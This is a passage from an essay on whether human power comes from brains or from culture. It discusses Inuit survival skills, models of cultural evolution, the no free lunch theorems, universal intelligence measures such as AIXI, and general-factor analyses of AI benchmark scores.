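The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues argue more directly for culture. In 1845, Sir John Franklin set out with two ships and three years' food to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Yet Boyd notes in *Culture* that the Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

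Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe what the sailors would have needed to know. To catch a seal in winter, an Inuit hunter found its breathing hole under the snow, smelled it to check that the seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He laid a bit of down over the opening and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon, a lamp that burned seal fat, and clothes of caribou skin, all of which took great skill to make. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to hunt seals, make skin clothes and manage dogs, and he survived.

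Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Inuit and about two years to use them, so brains were not enough. The comparison with Amundsen is imperfect, because he had a crew of six, while Franklin's officers had over a hundred men to feed. Lead poisoning and botulism may also have killed some of Franklin's men, according to *Cannibalism*, a review that discusses the expedition. But explorers have failed in much milder places too. In 1854, Isaac Strain led 27 men into the rainforest of Panama, where the Cuna people had lived for centuries. When the explorers' fishhook broke, they couldn't make a working replacement. They poisoned themselves on local plants and animals, and six died.

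The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they had lived in the same place all their lives. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years, the group had no kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them. When migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

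These cases show that individuals can't easily reinvent their culture's knowledge, but they don't show that brains matter little. Amundsen learned to live like the Netsilik in two winters, which a chimpanzee could not have done.

### Do larger groups keep more skills?

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a mathematical explanation for such losses. Suppose that each generation has N people, who all try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but some people do better than others, and β measures how widely the results vary. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will surpass the original through luck or insight. On average, the group's skill changes each generation by:

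−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N. If a skill is hard to copy, with α equal to 8β, it improves only in groups of more than about 1,700 people. For an easier skill, with α equal to 5β, about 80 people are enough. A group that shrinks should therefore lose the skills that are hardest to copy and keep the easy ones.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. He argued that over some 8,000 years Tasmanians lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs. Krist Vaesen and three colleagues rejected this account, concluding that the Tasmanian record doesn't fit the population models (Leiden University, 2016). According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians did give up simple bone tools, but they also made more complex things,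 including canoes and clothes. People may also abandon a tool because they no longer need it.

Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of running out of food and other resources predicts tool complexity better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu*. That paper also cites a count in which more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the idea that population size matters. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size had much less effect in the models when they defined and measured complexity differently.

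Experiments on group size have also given conflicting results. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. Only those who saw one design made planes that flew further over the generations, and they improved about as much as people who worked alone. Those who saw more designs may have had too much to remember.

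Group size is therefore doubtful as a general explanation of how skills accumulate. The boundary claim doesn't depend on that explanation, because the Polar Inuit relied on inherited skills regardless of what determines how quickly skills accumulate.

### Culturally inherited ways of thinking

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit some of their mental mechanisms from their culture, as well as the knowledge those mechanisms work on. Her view makes it harder to separate brains from culture. Reading is the clearest case, because a patch of cortex becomes specialized for it as people learn to read. Heyes thinks imitation, language and understanding other people's minds are also culturally inherited mechanisms.

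Heyes argues that children learn to imitate. This seems unlikely, because a child who copies a raised eyebrow has to match something she sees to a movement of her own that she can't see. Heyes proposes that she learns the match by association, when adults copy her expressions, when she looks in a mirror, and when people around her move in time with one another. On this account, genes supply a friendlier temperament, an interest in faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the learning and memory that other animals have.

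Some evidence supports her. A 2016 study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks. The babies stuck out their tongues just as often when an adult did something else as when the adult stuck out their tongue, so they showed no sign of being born able to imitate. In Nicaragua, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language, which had few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, and they improved after learning more of these signs.

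Heyes's case is weaker for language. Deaf children whose families don't sign often invent gestures with some grammatical structure, which suggests that children bring more to language than a general ability to learn.

If she is right about imitation, the children in Herrmann's study may have done well on social tasks partly because adults had been training them for two years. Her theory supports the boundary claim, since part of what looks like individual cognitive ability would be a product of culture. It fits the parts claim less well, because the same general learning mechanisms would build many of the specialised ones.

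### Could a lion use a spear?

Gloor accepted that tools matter but denied that this makes intelligence less important. He pointed out that early humans drove large animals to extinction on several continents. Baumann was uneasy about calling this an accomplishment, because a species isn't an agent with goals. In his view, humans filled a new niche, and some animals could not adapt. This is a fair objection to the word "accomplishment", but small bands of hunter-gatherers still had an effect that chimpanzees have never had, even if a changing climate contributed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural evolution of technology* that human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of other animals until recently, and this makes the effect more striking. The hunters had spears, fire and inherited knowledge of their prey, so the extinctions can't show what brains achieve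 without culture, but they do show that humans were powerful long before science or writing.

Gloor argued that a lion could do nothing with a weapon, and asked whether there could be a world full of tools for lions, in which lions made our lives miserable. Baumann thought this was physically possible, at least for chimpanzees or elephants, and Vinding imagined lions in powerful armour. But somebody would have to make, fit and repair the armour. An animal can benefit from a tool it doesn't understand, but it can't sustain a technology unless it can make or copy tools.

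Gloor added that chimpanzees would not get very far even in a society that did everything it could to educate them. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from 1947, but she learned to say only about four words. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people, did much better. In a study published in 1993, he responded correctly to 72 percent of 660 spoken requests, while a two-year-old girl managed 66 percent. So upbringing can do a lot for an ape, but children soon go far beyond that level. The biological differences between the species matter a great deal even when the surrounding culture is the same.

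He also suggested that there is a threshold of intelligence above which a species can benefit from culture. Vinding answered that people benefit from culture in many ways, some of which depend on good looks or an attractive voice, and that no single scale captures the abilities involved. He thinks progress involves crossing many thresholds. For example, better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and then to even better materials.

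Other animals provide some evidence for a threshold. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees do not dominate the lions and leopards they live alongside, which sometimes kill them. If chimpanzees are cleverer than these predators, their extra intelligence gives them little power, so something else must have changed for humans.

Henrich's model shows how there could be a threshold without a single scale of intelligence. In a group of 1,000 people, skill declines over the generations if α is 8β but grows if α is 7β. Slightly more accurate copying, perhaps because of better memory, more patience or steadier hands, can therefore turn loss into growth. Culture could then account for almost all of human power, even though a small difference between individuals had determined whether it could accumulate at all. The model is compatible with both Gloor's threshold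 and Vinding's many abilities.

Gloor also replied that intelligence is more useful in richer environments, where there are plenty of data, inventions with many uses, and a lot left to discover. He argued that a lion would eat Einstein but perhaps not an experienced local hunter, and that even a superintelligence might achieve nothing in the Stone Age. He gave poker as an exception, because good strategies are now so well known that the best players have less of an edge. Vinding replied that a richer society also has more capable rivals and more technology to master.

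Wages provide a rough test, with mixed results. Eric Hanushek and colleagues found in 2017 that employers pay a larger premium for skills such as numeracy in countries whose economies have grown faster, as Gloor would expect. But Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Dechter found in 2014 that the American wage premium for high scores on a cognitive test fell by 30 to 50 percent between the 1980s and the 2000s, although technology improved a great deal over that period.

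### Von Neumann and his classmates

Gloor's example of John von Neumann avoids the problem of comparing species. Von Neumann went to a good school in Budapest, but his classmates had the same teachers and books and did not become his equals. Vinding doubts that such a genius would be good at gaining power. He says that anyone looking for a brain suited to that should examine Vladimir Putin's or Donald Trump's, though their looks may also have helped them.

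Genius also cannot fully explain what humanity has achieved. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that many people of modest ability can, over generations, produce more sophisticated adaptations than any single genius could invent. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of inferior versions.

Vinding's 2020 essay uses chess ratings to argue against the idea that all humans are bunched together far below the limits of intelligence. A beginner is rated about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, and he cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. These figures also show how much people with the same kind of brain can differ in skill. Much of the gap between beginners and top players comes from practice and from studying other people's games, so chess is another case in which talent and culture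 work together.

### Facts and words

Human power can't be divided into a share from brains and a share from culture, because the two multiply, as a field's length and width do to give its area. But we can still explain differences in power, just as we can attribute a difference in area between two equally wide fields to their length. A child surpasses a chimpanzee raised in a similar home because of biology. A modern engineer surpasses someone who lived 100,000 years ago mainly because of culture, and von Neumann surpassed his classmates largely because of individual ability.

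Gloor and Vinding could agree on all of these comparisons. Saying that tools amplify intelligence, or that the brain is one tool among many, is a choice of words, and Gloor suspected that the disagreement "might be mostly semantics". Two other questions are factual: whether evolution or upbringing gives children their skill at learning from others, and whether extra ability becomes more valuable as tools accumulate. The answer to the second also matters for what a cleverer machine could do.

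The boundary claim is therefore right about the growth of human power since the Stone Age, which came mostly from things that people built and taught one another. But it would be wrong if it meant that cognitive ability matters little, because no other animal has been able to do much with the same tools.

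## Does mathematics allow a general problem-solver?

Human brains and cultures are products of one planet's history, so studying them can't show whether some other kind of mind could solve every sort of problem with a single method. Some AI researchers think mathematics rules this out, which would make the parts claim true of every possible mind. They rely mainly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s.

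### Three mushrooms

Suppose a person, an animal or a program sees some labelled examples and has to guess the labels of the rest. In 1996, David Wolpert proved that all such learners do equally well on the examples they haven't seen, averaged over every possible way of labelling them. With two possible labels, they are right half the time on average.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, such as three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, each either edible (yes) or not (no). A learner finds out that A is edible and has to guess whether B and C are. Four possibilities remain, and the table gives the number of correct guesses in each.

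| True labels of B and C | Learner guesses yes, yes | Learner guesses no, no | Learner guesses yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining strategy, guessing no for B and yes for C, also averages one. The same happens if A turns out to be inedible. A learner that generalises from A therefore does no better than one that assumes the opposite or flips a coin.

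*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general version by counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) labellings fit what it has seen. Each possible label for an unseen input appears in k^(n−m−1) of these labellings, or 1/k of them. In the mushroom case, 2² = 4 labellings fit, and 2¹ = 2 of them make B edible. Even a learner that has seen the labels of 999 out of 1,000 mushrooms can only guess the label of the last one.

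Evolution doesn't solve this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that respond to any number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range, and that survive a day only if they respond with the number they were shown. Suppose the original population contains every possible rule for responding in equal numbers, and the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors have been right three times, but only one in 19 of them will survive a new number on the fourth day, the same fraction as in the original population.

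Another theorem, which doesn't involve averages, shows that no learner can be the best at everything. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly but a different learner would do perfectly (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

### From the theorem to specialised minds

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies which tasks are likely to come up. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They describe human intelligence as "a collection of specialized capabilities", almost as Vinding does. For example, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better.

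Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

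They are right about the fraction, but the theorem applies equally to specialists. The mushroom example has only one domain, and a mushroom specialist does no better in it than anyone else. If all labellings were equally likely, nobody could learn even one narrow skill. People and animals do learn, so that assumption must be false in our world. The theorem therefore can't show that general learners are impossible here.

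A better argument from Goldfeder and colleagues is that resources are limited, so a system that puts all its energy and computing power into a few tasks should outperform one that spreads them over many. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design and training specific to that problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it. Training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each. But they acknowledge that it can also help when the tasks share structure, so the argument depends on how much structure real tasks share.

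### Why simplicity pays

The theorem treats every labelling as equally likely, and almost all labellings are noise. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, is a standard measure of how much pattern it contains. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin flips usually takes a program about as long as the list of results, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. At most one list in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the list.

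Learning becomes possible as soon as some patterns are more likely than others. Suppose, in the mushroom case, that B and C both being edible is twice as likely as each of the other three possibilities. It then has a probability of 40 percent, and the others have 20 percent each. On average, a learner that guesses yes for both mushrooms gets 60 percent of its guesses right, while one that guesses no for both gets only 40 percent right.

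Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are highly structured, that very different domains share much of this structure, and that neural networks are already biased toward simple patterns. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each fact. Networks designed for photographs did well when trained on these images, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks' bias toward simple solutions explained most of this success.

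In another experiment, the language model GPT-2 generated strings of ten symbols before any training, when its internal settings were random. It produced repetitive strings such as 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones, and training strengthened this tendency. The tendency therefore comes partly from the network's design and not only from human text.

They also considered whether people must choose by hand a suitable method for each problem. Suppose a program tries 100 million methods on 20,000 test examples and keeps the one that does best. With 99 percent probability, its accuracy on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. A general procedure can therefore choose the tool too, at least in principle.

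These results have limits. The GPT-2 experiment used repetition as its only measure of simplicity, and researchers tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern. Even so, a network built for photographs can also predict airline delays, which is good evidence against the idea that every domain needs its own kind of learner.

### Simple in which language?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept most of this but ask what makes a pattern simple. The length of a pattern's description depends on the language, and whichever patterns we prefer, someone could invent a language that gives them the shortest descriptions. We can't justify our usual preference by its past success, because the same counting argument applies to a series of problems. If every series is equally likely, we can learn nothing about the next problem from those we have already met.

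Their answer builds on a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving each a weight. A program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, and the program loses weight when it predicts badly. We can measure a predictor's loss by counting one bit when it gave a probability of one half to what happened, two bits for a quarter, and so on. If a program starts with weight w, the weighted average gives the observed sequence of events at least w times the probability that the program gave it. The average's total loss can therefore exceed the program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a program with a starting weight of 2^(−100), that is 100 bits, however long the predictions continue.

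Ebtekar and colleagues give this mixture access to all the learner's information, which could include a copy of the web. Languages and methods that people already use then have short descriptions, because a short program can look them up. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another method can predict much better only if its code already contains information about the answers that the learner lacks. So no realistic alternative would be much better, although the mixture's predictions could still be poor. This is a strong argument that one method of prediction could serve every domain if the learner had unlimited computing time.

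### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same preference for simplicity to define intelligence as a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
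- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit environment and about one in a million for a 20-bit one.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

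Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. They rank it below a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action a tenth of the time. That program plays chess terribly but can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. They don't know how people would score, but suspect that human brains are too specialised to do especially well.

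Some critics say the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because their measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. They are right, but the measure's ranking of agents then depends on the weights, which depend on a choice of programming language.

The choice of language matters a great deal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs languages that give a large weight to a world in which any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. An agent that starts with these weights will follow the routine and never learn that departing from it carries no such penalty. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that always does the same thing, scores close to the maximum under some language. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".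 Such languages are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick the right one. Vinding modelled his Intelligence 2 on this definition, so he can't rely on it for a neutral ranking of people, economies and machines.

### The agent that can't exist

Once someone has chosen a language, the agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter devised in 2000. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It uses these programs to predict what might follow each available action, assuming that it will also choose well later. It then takes the action with the highest average future reward, rules out any programs that the next observation contradicts, and starts again.

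No computer can run AIXI. To know what all the programs predict, it would have to know which of them will ever produce an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not even "limit-computable", meaning that no program is guaranteed to converge on AIXI's choices as it runs for longer. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described it as limit-computable. One reason it is not is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and no finite amount of computing can confirm such a tie. A version that accepts nearly the best action and defines future reward slightly differently is limit-computable, but its users would never know whether it had run for long enough.

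Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run. It considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, allows roughly 10³⁰ of them. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that needed much less computation. It sampled possible futures at random and considered only models that predict the next observation from recent ones. Leaving out most possible programs made the computation feasible, but it also meant the system was no longer universal. Without knowing the rules, the system learned noughts and crosses, some of Pac-Man, and a simplified form of poker. More recently, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural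 networks to imitate Solomonoff's method on the output of random programs. The networks do most of their computing during training, but they too can only approximate that method.

AIXI would also take time to become competent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better on Earth and worse in some other worlds. Access to stored information, as in the 2026 version of Solomonoff's method, would remove much of this handicap but not the need for unlimited computing.

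### Is general intelligence compact?

The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* examines whether a single method, not made up of many narrow ones, could efficiently solve the problems that arise in the real world. If so, general intelligence would be compact. The definition requires efficiency because random search eventually solves any problem with a finite number of possible answers. If no such method exists, a general mind has to be an ensemble, which combines many narrow methods and chooses among them.

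If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one domain should improve it in many others, including new ones. An ensemble would have to learn each domain more or less separately, so each improvement would be worth less. The essay argues that this would make AI progress much slower.

It cites face recognition as evidence for an ensemble. Some people with brain damage can recognise objects but not faces, and a few can recognise faces but not objects. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The finding about babies is weak evidence, because a general learner that saw mostly human faces would also specialise in them, just as part of a reader's brain comes to specialise in written words.

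The essay seems right not to count AIXI as compact, although its definition fits on one line. AIXI uses the same rules to weight programs and choose actions in every environment, but the programs that predict chess well differ from those that predict the weather well. Even the mathematical ideal of a general agent is therefore one shared procedure with an enormous library of narrow tools.

The essay acknowledges that an ensemble could also create new narrow methods when it needs them. If it were good at this in unfamiliar domains, the part that created the methods would be a general learner, and the two hypotheses would barely differ. Hanson's view of the brain has the same ambiguity.

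### Having skills and acquiring them

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes this distinction central. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from those it had seen before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after a million, the first counts as more intelligent.

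High skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce it by building in knowledge or giving a program huge amounts of practice. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any video game without understanding anything beyond its examples. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of Dota 2 in 2019 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days, weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

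Legg and Hutter would give a large enough table a high score, and they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient. This makes sense for finding out what a machine can do. Chollet's definition is more useful for the parts claim, which concerns how abilities arise. A thousand skills could come from a thousand separate pieces of engineering or from one process that learned them all, and you couldn't tell which from a list of the skills.

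Chollet doesn't think people are universal learners. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well. Human bodies can do many things they didn't evolve for, such as climbing Everest, but would be useless on Venus. He calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a contradiction, yet they admit that their own goal for AI is close to his definition. They want systems that quickly learn any useful task, and they measure success by the speed of learning. Such a system would be a general learner for most practical purposes.

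### What is left for evidence

The no free lunch theorem rules out a blank slate, since every learner needs some assumptions about which patterns are likely. It doesn't determine how many sets of assumptions a learner needs. One set might be enough if chess, grammar and chemistry share useful regularities; otherwise, a learner might need hundreds. Solomonoff's method would work in every domain with unlimited computing, so the mathematical case for many tools has to rest on limits on computing power.

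Researchers can measure how efficiently a system learns. They can train it in one domain and see whether it then needs fewer examples to learn an unrelated one, or compare it with specialists given the same amount of computation. The protein specialist might always do better on proteins, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, but the generalist could still be the better choice for a problem that nobody has built a specialist to solve.

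## Do AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones?

AI systems are easier to study than brains. Researchers can give a system thousands of test questions in a day, and they can read and change any number inside it. Most of this research concerns language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Companies compare these models on benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in subjects such as maths, programming and science. Researchers can use benchmark scores to study which abilities rise and fall together, and experiments inside the models to study how particular abilities work.

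### A general factor in benchmark scores

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied Spearman's method to language models instead of schoolchildren. They started with 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies and kept 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of maths, reading, reasoning and factual knowledge were all positively correlated with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

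Some of the difference from people comes from the tests. Half of them had at least 300 questions, and models don't get tired or nervous, so the models' scores are very reliable. The tests were also less varied than a good IQ test, and none measured spatial ability. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they are practically one test. Ilić and Gignac didn't call their factor "intelligence" because models might do well by having learned a lot rather than by being good at new problems.

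Studies of newer models have found an even stronger factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 421 model versions from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software over many steps. The main component accounted for 79 percent of the variance, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. The complexity scientist David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the figure at 90 percent, but he used only 19 models and five benchmarks.

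The research group Epoch AI relies on this pattern to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The method assumes that scores rise steadily with capability, except where a benchmark is so hard that a model gets 0 percent or so easy that it gets 100. An old model and a new one can be compared through a middling model that took an easy benchmark in common with the old one and a hard benchmark in common with the new one. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

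Fitting scores to a single scale always produces an index, whether or not AI systems have one general ability, so the index's accuracy is better evidence of that ability than its existence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index's predicted scores are close to the real ones. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which fell only to 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding.

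In Epoch AI's more varied collection, however, the main component accounted for only about half of the variance. A much weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at operating a computer from models that were good at visual tasks and very hard maths. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

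### Why do the scores rise together?

Thomson's dice showed that a general factor can arise from many independent parts. AI models' scores on different tests are also likely to rise and fall together because the models differ from one another far more than people do. One model may have a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as another and have been trained on a hundred times as much text. Similarly, a psychologist who tested toddlers, teenagers and adults together would find a huge general factor, mostly due to age.

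In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined how model size affects scores on 19 varied tasks. Size accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the variation in scores on each task. When he subtracted the score predicted from size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains a substantial part of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained.

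Kearns also argues that the dominant factor, with 72 percent of the shared variance, is largely a stand-in for size. In his own statistical model, which treats size as a cause of ability, two large factors of 41 and 36 percent replace it. But that model also rescales the scores to allow for the way they flatten out near the top and bottom of a test. When he rescaled the scores and left size out, he got almost the same two factors. The rescaling seems to have removed the dominant factor, so the result is little evidence that the factor reflects size. It does show that the apparent number of abilities can depend on how researchers process the test scores.

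Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so newer studies use release date instead. Later models have usually had more computing power, better data and better training methods. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the main factor. Controlling for date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with so few models the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to very large. In Krakauer's data, the main component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Both researchers still found only one factor that was clearly stronger than chance. Size could still be the cause of that factor, because companies release large and small models in the same month.

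Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up. In his data it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later figure comes from four models, too few to show a trend. Those models also did very well on some of the older benchmarks, and when all the models score near the top of a test, their scores vary too little to correlate much with their scores on other tests.

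He also subtracted the general factor and found that the remainders of the five scores had an average correlation of −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialised abilities. But subtracting something close to the average of five scores leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so when one is high the others tend to be low. Even random remainders would have an average correlation of about −0.25. The more interesting result is that advanced maths still went with advanced science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming.

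Zhu also tested whether one number is enough by hiding the scores on one benchmark and predicting them from the rest. For the work benchmarks, a model's average score predicted 77 percent of the variance, and a three-factor summary predicted 81 percent. The three-factor summary did better than the average with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with another family of methods. A single number probably leaves out some structure, but not much on these benchmarks.

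Epoch AI describes two worlds in which scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a company that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and companies do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Similarly, schools with good laboratories often have good playing fields because wealthy schools can afford both, even though building a laboratory does not improve the playing field.

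Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if improvements in one area spread freely to others. A good test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark for an unusual skill that no model was trained for follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what the models were trained on.

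### Strange intelligence

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. If every model were excellent at maths and poor at planning, the models that were better at maths might still be better at planning too, so their scores on the two would correlate.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to stay uneven, at least by human standards. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do, and "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses follow some other pattern. A strange intelligence can be superhuman in one domain and worse than most people in another. Even within one domain, it may combine great insight with mistakes that few people would make.

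Part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence comes from image-recognition programs, which can fail badly when someone changes a picture in a way that people can't see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 research showing that the programs respond consistently to real features of images that people don't notice. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which don't persuade anyone that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, and that a system with a high score on an IQ test may be unable to do much else.

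Eliminativists also argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. To build one, someone would have to list all the kinds of task, decide how much each matters, and combine the results, and another equally sensible list would rank the same systems differently. This is a serious problem when abilities are nearly independent, but less so when they correlate strongly, because most sensible lists then give similar rankings. Rankings of AI models on today's benchmarks are therefore fairly robust, while comparisons between models and people are not. Most people can solve simple visual puzzles that many models have found difficult, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions that the models answer well, so no single scale ranks people and those models correctly on both.

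In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test that year, a freely downloadable model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

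Yet models still have trouble with some ordinary professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from their group's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

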